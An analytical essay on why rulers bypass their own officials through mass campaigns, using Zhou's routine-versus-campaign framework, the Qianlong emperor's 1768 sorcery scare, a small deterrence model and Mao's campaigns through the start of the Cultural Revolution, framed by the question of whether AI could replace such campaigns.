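# Mass campaigns that rulers use against their own officials, and whether AI could replace them

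## Why rulers go around their own officials

A mass campaign is a temporary drive in which a state's leaders call on large numbers of ordinary people to act for a political goal. Governments have run such drives to bring in harvests, teach adults to read or wipe out pests. Some rulers have also used them against their own officials, asking the public to report officials, denounce them at meetings or take over their posts. Mao Zedong did this several times in China, most violently in the Cultural Revolution that began in 1966. Joseph Stalin, Mikhail Gorbachev and Hugo Chávez each bypassed a party or civil service by appealing directly to the public. AI systems now handle some of the messages between the public and the president's office in Russia and the United States, so whether rulers could use AI instead of mass campaigns has become a practical question.

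Both are kinds of bypass, in which a ruler tries to get information, pressure or action from the public without going through the normal chain of officials. Rulers bypass their own officials, even though they can usually dismiss them, because of what happens to reports and orders on their way through a large organisation.

### The delegation problem

A ruler must rely on officials who know more than the ruler does and want different things. Economists study this as the principal–agent problem, which this section calls the delegation problem. An official in a distant county knows how large the harvest was and who stole from the granary, but the ruler knows only what the official wrote down. The official may want a promotion, a quiet life, or a share of the grain, and writes reports that help him get it.

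Size makes this worse. In *The Logic of Governance in China*, the sociologist Xueguang Zhou draws on the economists Preston McAfee and John McMillan to argue that as an organisation grows, its chain of command lengthens, private knowledge scatters among more people, and the losses grow faster than the organisation does.

Officials filter what they report to their superiors. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) compares internal communications between a monitoring agency and upper-level officials in China with complaints that citizens had posted online. According to Stanford News (2018), complaints that accused city officials of embezzlement, graft or violence were less likely to be passed up than complaints about pollution or education policy. The leadership was therefore less likely to learn about official wrongdoing, the subject on which it most needed information.

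Officials also use rules to protect themselves, since it is hard to blame someone who followed procedure. But Zhou argues in *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China* that rules protect Chinese officials less than they protect officials in the kind of bureaucracy Max Weber described. In Weber's bureaucracy, rules also bind the boss, and a subordinate can appeal to them. A Chinese official, under the emperors or the Communist Party, answers to a superior who can step in at any time and whose personal opinion decides the official's career. Chinese officials therefore act more cautiously and put much effort into patrons and friends.

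Local alliances grow from those friendships. Zhou, who visited a township in northern China several times a year between 2004 and 2015, lists collusion among local officials, who cover for colleagues they ought to check, as one of the most stubborn problems of Chinese government. Officials in the capital also find it hard to tell whether a county that departs from an order is adapting it sensibly or ignoring it. Zhou notes that superiors have described the same behaviour either way, depending on the political climate.

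Some of this filtering does not harm the ruler. An official may be right, for example, not to pass village gossip on to the capital.

### Routine and campaign

To explain how Chinese rulers have dealt with the problem over several centuries, Zhou distinguishes two mechanisms. Routine administration is government by standing offices, fixed rules and an ordinary chain of command. Campaign-style mobilisation suspends much of that. The top leader names one goal, orders cut across departments, deadlines shrink, and penalties become harsher and less predictable. Routine administration is the norm, and it resumes after the campaigns that occasionally interrupt it.

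He explains the switching using transaction cost economics, Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson's work on why some business takes place inside firms and some in markets. Whenever people with different interests and different information work together, somebody must specify the task, inspect the result, coordinate the parts and provide the incentives. The costs of doing this vary with the form of organisation. When they get too high under the existing form, people look for another.

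Zhou gives several reasons why routine government is especially difficult in China. A government is a monopoly, so no competitor exposes its failures or takes over its work, and problems pile up. Information has to pass up through a very long hierarchy. Local conditions vary so much that officials must bend central policy to fit them, which makes their superiors suspicious. And inspectors have too much to oversee. A campaign temporarily avoids some of these problems by forcing every level of government to attend to the same thing at once. But officials use the freedom it gives them to settle scores and pursue private interests, the campaign spreads beyond the limits the leader intended, and the leader has to go back to routine government.

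Zhou names three occasions when a leader switches from routine administration to a campaign: a disaster that routine cannot handle, a crisis that exposes a fault in the routine, and a change of policy at the top that existing routines do not fit. The leader also needs the authority to override the rules, which emperors had as sons of heaven. Zhou argues that the Communist Party inherited a version of this authority by presenting itself as an organisation that understands the laws of history and may therefore interrupt the work of its own government offices.

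This description usefully corrects the idea that campaigns are merely the whims of dictators, but as an explanation it is less rigorous than its economic language suggests. Zhou does not measure the disadvantages of either routine administration or campaigns, so readers may be tempted to infer from the outbreak of a campaign that the disadvantages of routine had become too great. The alternation is also less regular than the word suggests. By a count that Zhou cites, Mao's China went through 25 campaigns in 27 years, which left little time for routine to return between them. Zhou also thinks that campaigns lose force as they become habitual.

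A ruler must judge whether routine administration is failing from reports by the same officials the ruler has begun to distrust. The ruler's belief about the officials sets off the campaign, and in Zhou's own leading example that belief was half wrong.

### The sorcery scare of 1768

Philip Kuhn's *Soulstealers* (1990) is a history of a panic under the Qianlong emperor of the Qing dynasty. Early in 1768, rumours spread through the lower Yangtze region that sorcerers were stealing souls. In the most common version, a sorcerer clipped the end of a man's queue, the long braid that the dynasty required Chinese men to wear, and recited spells over the hair, and the victim then fell ill and died. Villagers turned on strangers, especially begging monks, and mobs killed at least two people.

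Local officials mostly thought the stories were nonsense. One magistrate gave 25 strokes of the cane to a man who had tried to hire a mason to bewitch his nephews. Other officials tortured monks until they confessed. But provincial officials saw that the confessions contradicted one another, and accusers took back what they had said. By early summer, according to The China Project's *The Emperor investigates soulstealing* (2020), the bureaucracy considered the affair a hoax and the matter closed.

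Officials found it harder to decide whether to tell the emperor about sorcerers than whether sorcerers existed. According to Zhou, an official who reported a false alarm looked foolish, but one who kept quiet might later be charged with concealment. Mike Dash History's *Sorcerers and soulstealers* (2016), a detailed retelling of Kuhn, adds that silence also had an advantage, because an official could hardly be blamed for failing to prosecute a crime if he could plausibly say he had never heard of it. Many kept quiet, but the emperor found out from informants, mainly trusted Manchus, who wrote to him without the governors' knowledge.

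The emperor took the rumours far more seriously than his officials had. The queue was the sign of submission to the Manchus, who had conquered China in the previous century, and the law treated cutting it as rebellion. He suspected that someone was using sorcery as a cover for sedition and that his officials were hiding it. He pressed Gaojin hardest, the governor-general of three provinces with more than seventy million people. Gaojin answered that there had been rumours but no cases. The emperor did not believe that one region could have had no cases when others had reported several, and Gaojin then had to admit that the rumours went back to the spring.

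So the emperor was right that his officials had hidden something from him, but he wrongly concluded from this that the matter was important. They had hidden it largely because they thought it was trivial.

He demanded the transcripts of every interrogation, found that magistrates had let many suspects go, and ordered them arrested again. Officials had to seize new suspects even when names and descriptions did not match. Under this pressure, Zhou writes, they gave up their own judgement and looked for conspirators. They used torture to extract confessions. A beggar named Zhang Si confessed that a tall stranger had offered him 500 cash for every queue he clipped and had given him a stupefying powder. Another suspect named a master sorcerer, the monk Mingyuan, and the temple where he lived, but investigators could find neither. Under further interrogation, suspects said that the masters were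 on the move, so each failure to find them became a reason to search harder.

The hunt collapsed after the emperor had the surviving suspects sent to the Grand Council, his inner circle of ministers. According to Mike Dash History, the councillors stopped using torture and the stories changed almost at once. A constable admitted planting evidence on a monk. Zhang Si now said that a village headman had framed him after a quarrel over half a piece of steamed bread. The scissors from his pack were too blunt to cut hair, and the powder did nothing. He died in prison soon afterwards from the effects of his earlier interrogation.

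By November the emperor had called off the campaign. The official account blamed his officials for using too much torture, so he did not have to admit that there had been nothing to find. He punished a few of them. *Philip Kuhn* (Jenne, 2024) reports that dozens of people were arrested and that several were maimed or died in custody.

Historians differ a little on what the emperor wanted. Jenne holds that his real target was the bureaucracy. Kutcher (1997), in *The Death of the Xiaoxian Empress*, summarises Kuhn as arguing that government had become too complex for the emperor to control through routine, so he needed political campaigns to assert himself. Kuhn also takes the emperor's fear of sedition seriously. The two readings are compatible, since a ruler can act on both fear of sedition and resentment of his officials without separating them.

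This was a campaign in Zhou's sense but not a mass campaign, because officials carried it out without calling on the public. The emperor sent his orders down the ordinary chain, and the same governors, magistrates and constables who had hushed the matter up now made the arrests. Investigators even kept their inquiries quiet for fear of spreading the panic. Even the back channel to the Manchu informants was not a bypass, because it did not reach the public.

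Going around his officials probably would not have helped the emperor in this case, because the villagers were the ones who believed in soulstealers. If he had invited them to write to him directly, he would have received thousands of sincere accusations against beggars and monks, and he would have cut out the officials, the one group in the system that doubted the stories.

### What a bypass can do

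Rulers who have appealed to the public against their officials have often had several aims at once. Four of these are to get information, frighten officials, replace them, and gain a popular mandate. An appeal may achieve one of these aims and fail at the others.

The most obvious reason is to get information. As Talgatova (2026) observes in *Information Control in Autocracies*, an autocrat needs credible information about the elite's intentions and the public's grievances. Citizens can supply some of both, since they see the county official every day. But they also have their own quarrels, and they may hold back or flatter if they think they could be punished for what they write. Going around officials informs the ruler only if the messages are roughly true and no official sorts them first. Officials did sort the complaints that Pan and Chen studied.

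A bypass can frighten officials even when the ruler reads very little of what comes in, as long as they think the ruler might read it. In an experiment reported in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments through their websites. About a third replied to the plain request, and counties were more responsive when the request included a threat to complain to a higher level of government. This fairly mild fear improved service, whereas the fear of 1768 led officials to manufacture evidence. Frightening officials can make it harder for the ruler to learn the truth, since frightened officials will report whatever they think the ruler wants to hear.

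Replacing officials requires much more of the public, which has to supply people who can do the work. A lack of substitutes can leave a ruler unable to act against his officials at all. Kutcher describes a scandal from earlier in the same reign. In 1748 the emperor's wife died, and he held that any official who shaved within the hundred days of mourning deserved death. He had one officer beheaded. Then more names came in, including men at the top of provincial government, and he found that there were too many offenders to punish. He told his governors not to look deeply into cases that had not yet surfaced, and he excused a number of the guilty on the ground that they had only copied their superiors, though at least one of them had given a different excuse. He would have had more choice if he'd had replacements available from outside the government.

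The popular mandate concerns the ruler's right to act more than the officials' behaviour. A ruler who breaks the state's own rules, or removes colleagues who hold office under them, has to justify overriding those rules. The Qianlong emperor could claim heaven's authority. A party secretary or an elected president can't, but can use a crowd in the square or a few million letters instead. For this purpose, the messages have to be numerous and visible enough to convince the ruler's rivals, whether or not they are true or anyone reads them.

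### When fear makes officials obey

Punishing more officials may achieve nothing, even though frightening them looks the easiest of the four because a ruler with police and prisons can always punish more people. A small model with invented numbers illustrates why more punishment may fail.

Let *p* be the chance that an official who disobeys gets punished, and *q* the chance that an official gets punished despite obeying. Let *F* be the size of the penalty and *c* the cost of obeying, in effort, lost income or broken friendships. An official who disobeys expects to lose *p* × *F*. An official who obeys pays *c* for certain and still expects to lose *q* × *F*. Obeying is at least as good a choice when

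(*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ *c*

Take *F* = 10 and *c* = 1.

| | *p* | *q* | Expected loss if disobeying | Expected loss if obeying | (*p* − *q*) × *F* | Does the official obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Targeted campaign | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Indiscriminate campaign | 0.90 | 0.85 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | No |

An official's incentive to obey depends on how much obeying lowers his chance of being punished, which is the gap between *p* and *q*. Weak supervision fails because officials risk little by disobeying. The targeted campaign gives them more than enough incentive to obey. The indiscriminate campaign punishes almost everyone, so obeying makes officials little safer, and their incentive to obey is exactly the same as under weak supervision.

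The ruler could try a heavier penalty instead. Doubling *F* to 20 brings both failing cases up to the threshold of 1. But in the indiscriminate campaign, the obedient official now expects to lose 18 and will seriously consider options the model leaves out, such as fleeing, bribing the accusers, denouncing a colleague first, or joining other officials against the ruler.

The model also assumes that the ruler can recognise obedience. In 1768 the emperor wanted the truth about the sorcerers, but there were none. Governors who said so angered him, while a governor who sent him a confession extracted by torture was safe for the time being. For honest reporting, *q* was therefore higher than *p*. This makes the left-hand side of the inequality negative, so raising the penalty only makes honesty less attractive.

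To keep *q* low, a ruler has to know which officials disobeyed, and officials tend to hide this. Accusations from the public are one way to find out, but they also reflect the accusers' motives. In Zhang Si's case, the motive was a quarrel over bread.

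## Mao's campaigns against officials, 1951–1965

Mao Zedong, whose Chinese Communist Party (CCP) took power in 1949, believed that officials who lost touch with ordinary people would govern badly, and he had a doctrine for preventing this. Between 1951 and 1965 he launched four campaigns that put officials under heavy pressure. The party called on people outside the leadership to take part in all four, but its own committees and officials ran them.

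### The mass line

In *Some Questions Concerning Methods of Leadership*, Mao (1943) told party workers that all correct leadership is "from the masses, to the masses", a doctrine Communists call the mass line. Party workers were to collect the scattered ideas of ordinary people, study them, and turn them into a policy. They were then to take the policy back and explain it until people accepted it as their own and acted on it. Finally, they were to judge the policy by its results and start the cycle again.

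This is a sensible way to run a village. An organiser who has to persuade farmers to dig a canal will soon hear from them if it is in the wrong place. But the doctrine leaves the party to study the public's ideas, and nobody outside the party checks whether its leaders have summed them up correctly. Since party workers keep explaining a policy until people agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the policy was right.

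The doctrine both threatened and protected officials. Mao wanted activists who came forward during a struggle to replace leaders who proved inferior to them. But he also told higher bodies to pass every task through the leader of the organisation below, so that this leader would take responsibility for it. A local party secretary was therefore in charge of organising the people who might replace him. Liu Shaoqi, later Mao's second-in-command, warned in 1945 against both following the masses when they were wrong and pushing slogans on them that they did not accept. Party officials themselves had to judge which of these mistakes they were making.

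### The Three Antis, 1951–52

The first of the four campaigns attacked corruption, waste and bureaucracy among cadres, the salaried officials of the party and state. In *On the Struggle Against the "Three Evils" and the "Five Evils"*, Mao (1951) called for "a good clean-up in the whole Party" that would uncover every case, concentrate its attack on the most corrupt, and re-educate the smaller embezzlers. His New Year message for 1952 called on all the people and cadres of the country to join in, but the working orders were narrower. The party's Northwest Bureau, in instructions circulated by the CCP Central Committee (1951), aimed to mobilise "the whole party and all staff", so it expected mainly colleagues and subordinates to come forward.

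The CCP Central Committee kept control of the campaign by demanding reports. Its *Directive on Issues Related to the "Three-anti" Campaign* required every party committee at county level and above to report to the Central Committee, and made failure to report a breach of party discipline. In December 1951 the Central Committee also told regional and provincial committees to arrange the struggle "in a unified manner". Mao would therefore have learned about corruption in a province largely from the committee that governed it.

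It is harder to tell how officials protected themselves in this campaign than in the later ones. *The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954*, a collection of documents on the period from commonprogram.science, describes cadres who fell back on familiar techniques and language, even when these were unsuitable, because they feared making a political mistake.

In January 1953, Mao judged in *Combat Bureaucracy, Commandism and Violations of the Law and of Discipline* (1953) that the Three Antis campaign had basically solved the problems of corruption and waste among many cadres at the four upper levels of government. His evidence would have included reports from officials at those levels. He later complained that the Three Antis and the Five Antis, a companion campaign aimed at business owners, had dealt only with bourgeois ideas related to corruption and waste, while other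 mistakes of principle, such as a tendency towards capitalism, survived. Investigators could count missing money, but Mao needed people to talk in order to learn what cadres thought about socialism.

### The invitation of 1957 and its reversal

In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in a secret speech, and revolts followed in Eastern Europe. Mao responded by inviting criticism of his own party in the Hundred Flowers Campaign. *Mao Zedong*, Meyskens's history of the dictatorship, explains that this was unusual because the party had organised people into workplaces and collectives with few connections between them, so they usually took their grievances to local cadres. Mao was now asking them to speak about the regime as a whole, and for a few weeks he had something close to a channel that bypassed his officials.

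Intellectuals, students, ordinary citizens and many younger cadres responded with complaints about the lack of democracy, the rush to collective farming and the arbitrary behaviour of officials. In June 1957 Mao declared his critics "rightists" and launched the Anti-Rightist Movement against them. Deng Xiaoping, the party's general secretary, coordinated the movement nationally. Mao summoned the provincial party secretaries to Qingdao and told them to find the rightists in their provinces.

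So party secretaries now decided who had attacked the party, although their own conduct had been one of the subjects of complaint. The official criteria for labelling someone a rightist included opposition to one-party rule, to Mao's policies and to earlier campaigns. They also included criticism of one's superiors, so an official could label someone for complaining about him. By the official count, the party labelled 552,877 people as rightists. Penalties ranged from demotion to years of forced labour. In the 1980s the party cleared all but 96 of them.

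Officials made up an average of 60 percent of the people labelled rightists, according to figures from 83 county gazetteers, the local histories that Chinese counties publish (He and Wu, 2025, *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*). Some victims suspected that Mao had invited criticism as a trap, but most recent accounts describe him as surprised by how much of it there was.

### Who purged hardest

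Some provincial leaders carried out the order much more zealously than others. The political scientist Jingyuan Qian (2023) argues that the officials Mao trusted least punished the most people, because they had the most to prove. He makes this argument in a chapter of *Regime Consolidation, Bureaucratic Compliance, and Political Control in Modern China* that he adapted from a paper with Steve Bai.

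Before 1949 some communists had fought in the Red Army under Mao, and others had worked under false names in cities that the Nationalist government controlled. Mao knew the soldiers but distrusted the underground agents, whose records were patchy and who often could not prove what they had told the police after an arrest. The agents had also worked alongside the kind of educated city people that the 1957 campaign targeted. Persecuting such people required a sacrifice from the agents, which made it a convincing way to demonstrate loyalty.

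Neighbouring Jiangsu and Shanghai illustrate the argument. Jiangsu's party secretary, Jiang Weiqing, had served under Mao since the 1920s. By Jiang's account, Mao visited in July 1957 and demanded to know why Jiang had found no rightists on the provincial committee. Jiang answered that anyone who said nine right things out of ten deserved 90 points. Mao slammed the table. Jiang told Mao to appoint somebody else, since Jiang himself was the boss of Jiangsu's rightists. Mao calmed down and said Jiang need not push too hard. Jiangsu labelled 13,349 people as rightists, the smallest share of any province, and Jiang kept senior posts until Mao died.

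Shanghai's party secretary, Ke Qingshi, had worked underground, and in the 1940s party members had accused him of spying for the Nationalists. His wife killed herself over the accusation. Ke privately told a colleague that prosecuting so many people did no good, but in public he called for unconditional submission to Mao's guidance and denounced writers and artists he had known for decades. Shanghai labelled the largest share in the country.

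Qian finds the same pattern across provinces. The 12 provinces governed by former underground agents labelled an average of 1.18 people per 1,000 as rightists, compared with 0.74 in the 15 governed by Red Army veterans. After controlling for the leader's age, education and rank and for conditions in the province, Qian still finds about 40 percent more labelling under former agents. The pattern also appears across 91 cities. To compare the severity of punishment, Qian uses the party's internal decisions on 544 prominent rightists. In cases decided by provincial or ministry chiefs, people under a former agent were about 11 percentage points more likely to get forced labour or prison. Most of this difference came from agents with a second mark against them, such as an arrest before 1949 or a landlord family.

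The last result is the most persuasive, because it is hard to think of another reason why men with two black marks would punish more harshly than men with one. The provincial result is less reliable, because the regression has about ten control variables and only 27 provinces. The story about Jiang comes from his own memoir, published in 1996, long after the party had admitted that the campaign went too far.

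Officials' local ties may have mattered as well as trust from above. *Social Embeddedness, Local Officials and China's Great Famine* (Hu, Yao and You, 2023) finds that officials serving in their home regions persecuted fewer people in 1957. A study by He and Wu found no similar effect among county party secretaries serving in their home provinces.

If Qian is right, the same order from Mao gave his officials different incentives. Jiang could disobey at little risk. Ke faced a high *p*, the chance of punishment for disobeying, even if he only showed too little enthusiasm, so he sacrificed his friends to protect himself. Mao could not judge loyalty by the number of rightists a province reported, since an official he had every reason to trust reported the fewest.

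### What people learned

Meyskens writes that intellectuals and administrators learned from 1957 to keep quiet and do as the party said when it asked for criticism. This was reasonable, because anyone deciding whether to answer a ruler's invitation has to guess how the ruler will feel after reading the answers, and the ruler may not know this himself. Meanwhile, the people a critic has criticised remain in office, and the record of what he said survives. Even a sincere invitation is therefore dangerous to accept unless something stops the ruler from changing his mind, and nothing in Mao's China did.

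After 1957, it also became harder for Mao to learn what people thought by asking them again. Silence could mean that they were content or that they were afraid, and praise was no more informative. People's trust in such invitations is hard to restore once a ruler has broken his word.

The lesson reached some people more than others. The counties for which He and Wu found a record averaged 180 victims each, well under one in a thousand of the population. Most peasants had neither answered the invitation nor suffered for it. But the victims included people whose job was to write reports, and their colleagues had seen what happened to them.

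### The Great Leap Forward as a failure of reporting

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive to raise farm and factory output very quickly. The party mobilised almost the whole country. Villagers joined communes, dug irrigation works and made steel, and about 41 million people left farming in a single year. Mao bypassed the central planners by relying on provincial and county officials, who set the targets and reported the results.

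*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), a preliminary economic study, traces how officials' reports became inaccurate. Early in 1958 Mao attacked two senior colleagues, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, for excessive caution, and both had to confess their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi joined the Politburo, the party's top committee. Officials could see from these events which kind of report Mao liked.

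In June 1958 a commune in Henan announced a wheat harvest equivalent to about 15 tonnes per hectare, which would be exceptional even today. Other places announced larger harvests within days, and by September Qinghai was claiming 64 tonnes per hectare. The highest claim for rice was about 450 tonnes per hectare. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their grain output for the year. Jilin's overstatement was the smallest, at 13.4 percent, while Shandong's was 307.8 percent.

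These numbers did harm because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. According to He and Wu, the government required officials to buy 80 to 90 percent of a collective's surplus. An example with the 80 percent rate and otherwise invented figures shows what happens when a village overstates its harvest by half.

| | Honest report | Inflated report |
|---|---|---|
| True harvest | 100 | 100 |
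| Reported harvest | 100 | 150 |
| Village needs | 80 | 80 |
| Reported surplus | 20 | 70 |
| State takes 80 percent of the surplus | 16 | 56 |
| Grain left in the village | 84 | 44 |

When the grain did not turn up, officials who had reported it could not easily admit that it had never existed. They accused farmers of hiding it and searched their homes.

Central leaders knew that the harvest figures were inflated but still believed far too much of them. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, with 375 million guaranteed, after making what he took to be a generous allowance for exaggeration. The true figure was about 200 million. Mao worried about what to do with all the grain and proposed planting less. The area sown fell by about 10 percent in 1959. Output fell too, yet the state collected more grain than the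 year before and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died of famine in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Estimates of deaths for the whole famine range from 16 million to more than 30 million.

Fan and colleagues infer which officials knew about the famine from how they moved grain. Central leaders decided how much grain to take out of each province or send in, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to villages. Provinces with more severe famine sold more grain back to villages in 1959 or even earlier, but central leaders did not adjust transfers to the famine's severity until 1961. This inference depends on the assumption that central leaders would have helped if they had known. That is debatable, but they did help after the floods of 1954, when they cut Hubei's quota and sent grain in.

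Still, the central leaders had some warning. In 1959 they received a few reports of shortage and told the officials who had sent them to find their own solutions. A few months later the officials reported that the problem was under control. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the false harvest figures, and Mao purged him. After that, even fewer people wanted to report accurately. Xue Muqiao, a former head of the national statistics bureau, recalled advising provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders and keep the true figures to themselves in case anyone asked.

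As in the sorcery scare of 1768, officials who reported honestly risked angering the ruler. But this time the public knew the truth, since villagers could see how little they had to eat. Mao could have learned what he most needed to know by asking them directly. He eventually tried something similar on a tiny scale. After learning in October 1960 of the disaster in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died, he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

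### Ambition and fear in the Leap

Some provinces took much more grain than others. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, proposed that ambition explained much of the difference. They compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternates, the rank below. Alternates had a great deal to gain from promotion, while full members usually could rise no further because the Politburo was practically closed to anyone without a distinguished record from the revolutionary wars (Abandoned Footnotes, *Careerists and Ideologues in China's Great Leap Famine*, 2011). Kung and Chen reported that under alternates, excess grain procurement was about 3 percent higher and the excess death rate was higher by about 1.11 per 1,000 people. They calculated that political rank alone explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

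These figures are no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors in how it described some of its models and compiled its indicators, which would make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable. The editors refer readers to two later articles, one by critics and one by Kung. Kung's article, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line between the two grades, and found a gap in grain procurement three times the average gap. This narrower comparison should better separate rank from other differences between the leaders, but Kung was revisiting his own disputed finding. It remains plausible that ambitious officials took more grain, but there is no trustworthy estimate of how much more.

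He and Wu focus instead on fear, and connect the Leap to the purge of 1957–58. They compared the number of people purged in 1,389 counties with what happened there afterwards. They count grain extraction as excessive when the state left a county less than 165 kilograms per person for the year, roughly what people need to avoid going hungry. A county with 226 purge victims was about 11 percentage points more likely to fall below that level than a county with 55, and its famine death rate was about 8 percent higher. Counties with more victims were also more likely to have announced miraculous harvests in the *People's Daily*, though this link is statistically weaker. He and Wu found no similar pattern for the Three and Five Antis. They think this is because the 1957 purge had punished people for questioning grain policy itself, so the survivors were afraid to question it again.

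To get closer to cause and effect, He and Wu compare counties on either side of an old civil war front line. Those that the communists captured later had more purge victims in 1957 and more famine deaths in 1960. This is good evidence only if late capture did not affect the famine in any other way, and He and Wu suggest that the late-captured counties had kept more officials from the old regime. Their main comparison, between counties with many and few victims, is stronger because the two groups had followed similar paths until the Leap began. They also find no sign that the purge increased turnover among county party secretaries, so the most likely explanation is that it changed how the surviving officials behaved.

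### The Socialist Education Movement, 1963–65

After the famine, the party retreated from the Great Leap Forward and let many families farm for themselves. Mao worried that the countryside was drifting back to capitalism and that village cadres were becoming a new privileged class. In 1963 he launched the Socialist Education Movement, also known as the Four Cleanups, to clean up politics, the economy, organisation and thought.

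This time the party asked poorer peasants to speak out about their village leaders, and it sent work teams to collect the answers rather than relying on those leaders. Work teams are temporary groups of officials sent from above to investigate or take over a locality. About 3.5 million officials and students went to the countryside, many of the senior officials reluctantly.

Work teams arrived as strangers who needed somewhere to sleep and someone to explain the accounts. Village leaders could provide both, and teams that accepted their help tended to compromise with them. The leaders could also protect themselves by "turning away the spearpoint", which meant directing the accusations at victims of earlier campaigns, such as former landlords or people the party had condemned in 1957.

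Liu Shaoqi tried to solve the problem by strengthening the work teams. His wife, Wang Guangmei, spent several months in the village of Taoyuan in Hebei province with a team that quietly gathered complaints from poor peasants before confronting the cadres. In September 1964 revised rules put the work teams in charge of the whole movement. Large teams moved in, pushed local leaders aside and decided for themselves who was guilty. This dealt with collusion in the village, but it put peasants under another set of officials. Anyone who had accused a neighbour also had to live beside that neighbour's family after the team left. Some Chinese sources put the toll of the whole movement at 77,560 deaths and more than 5.3 million people persecuted.

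Mao disliked these methods. In January 1965 he issued a directive known as the Twenty-Three Articles, which criticised the teams' secrecy and their reliance on sheer numbers. It also made the campaign's main target people in power within the party who were taking the capitalist road. It said some of them might be working in provincial offices or even in the departments of the Central Committee. Liu was still head of state and the second most powerful man in the party.

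### Was Mao looking for a way around the party?

The four campaigns can be read as a search for a way to control officials that they could not evade. Mao tried investigation inside the party, then public criticism, then pressure for results, then outside teams, and each time officials found a way to protect themselves. By 1965 he had identified the party's own leaders as the problem, and the next year he set the student Red Guards on them. Qian's wider argument gives this reading some support. He holds that Mao used campaigns to control officials, and that citizens who attacked local bureaucrats could make the centre less dependent on those bureaucrats for information.

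But Qian finds citizens doing that work only in the Cultural Revolution. In his account, Mao's government controlled officials in the early 1950s by putting rival factions in the same county, and in 1957 by relying on the anxiety of those it distrusted. Neither method bypassed the party. The campaigns also had other purposes. Meyskens describes campaigns as the party's ordinary way of setting goals and moving resources, including for land reform and building industry. The Great Leap Forward aimed to increase grain and steel production. And when Mao did hear from the public directly in 1957, rather than through officials, he sided with the officials.

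That choice is hard to explain if Mao was already looking for a way to stop depending on the party. He more likely kept using the party to correct itself, and gradually came to favor using outsiders only after the famine and his quarrel with Liu over the work teams. Even the Twenty-Three Articles kept work teams and party committees in charge of the movement, so the officials the document named as suspects still outranked the people who were supposed to investigate them.

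## How Mao turned the public against the party in 1966

Mao's earlier campaigns had mostly left the party to investigate itself. In 1966 he found people who would attack party officials without the party's permission, but first he had to control the means of reaching them. In late 1965 he could not rely even on the party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*. At his secret request, the Shanghai critic Yao Wenyuan had attacked *Hai Rui Dismissed from Office*, a play in which a corrupt emperor sacks an honest official. Yao read the play as a defence of Peng Dehuai, whom Mao had purged in 1959 for criticising the Great Leap Forward. The playwright, Wu Han, was deputy mayor of Beijing, and the mayor, Peng Zhen, at first kept Yao's article out of the newspaper.

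### Taking control of the centre

By May 1966 Mao had removed four men who could have obstructed him: Peng Zhen, who ran the capital; Lu Dingyi, who ran the party's Propaganda Department; Yang Shangkun, who ran the office that handled the leaders' internal communications; and Luo Ruiqing, the chief of the army's general staff. Mao did not need to mobilize the public to do this, because other leaders approved the dismissals at party meetings, although many of them were unenthusiastic or unsure of his aims.

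In a circular of 16 May, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China (1966) dissolved the Group of Five, Peng's committee for overseeing cultural policy. It accused Peng of wanting criticism to proceed "under direction" and "with the approval of the leading bodies concerned", which had been the normal way to run a campaign. It warned that the party was still training "persons like Khrushchev" as successors. The circular went to party committees down to county level, and because it named no one, officials there could not tell whether Mao meant them.

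The circular also created the Cultural Revolution Group, directly under the Politburo's Standing Committee. Mao's longtime secretary Chen Boda led it, and its members included Yao and Mao's wife, Jiang Qing. The group took over the campaign from the Propaganda Department and later absorbed many of that department's functions. But it had no provincial or county offices to carry out its instructions, so it needed the press and radio to tell people what Mao wanted. In May it still answered to the Standing Committee, whose members included Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping.

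### A poster on national radio

On 25 May Nie Yuanzi, a party secretary in the philosophy department of Peking University, and six colleagues put up a wall poster accusing the university's leaders of holding back the Cultural Revolution. They complained that the university "has not yet made a move", in the translation of Red Flag's *Selection of Revolutionary Big-Character Posters* (1966). According to the journal Education About Asia, senior Maoist radicals had instructed Nie to act.

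Mao had national radio broadcast the poster on 1 June, and the *People's Daily* then printed it with praise. Until then, the university's party committee and the city committee above it had decided how far anyone could criticise the university's leaders. They lost that control once the party's own media had endorsed the poster, and party committees elsewhere could no longer be sure of keeping theirs.

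Students had to work out what the endorsement meant for them. Zheng's *Passion, Reflection, and Survival*, a study of Qinghua University in Beijing, describes a first-year student named Wang Fan who spent the whole afternoon of 3 June thinking about the articles. He was a probationary party member and had a lot to lose. Walder (2006) explains in *Ambiguity and Choice in Political Movements* that a good political record led to party membership and better jobs, but one serious political error could cancel years of work.

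The same system explains why students mobilised so quickly. Qinghua had 1,390 student party members, and Walder estimates that another 850 students were class or Youth League leaders. These students already met in small groups and were used to answering calls from above. Mao therefore began bypassing the party by using its own network of activists. On 13 June the leadership suspended classes nationwide, which gave students time to take part.

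### The quarrel over the work teams

Mao was away from Beijing that spring and early summer. Liu and Deng consulted him in Hangzhou and then sent work teams to the city's schools and universities to restore party control. Mao's supporters later accused the teams of suppressing the students and protecting officials. The teams did often suppress students, but they mostly did not protect officials.

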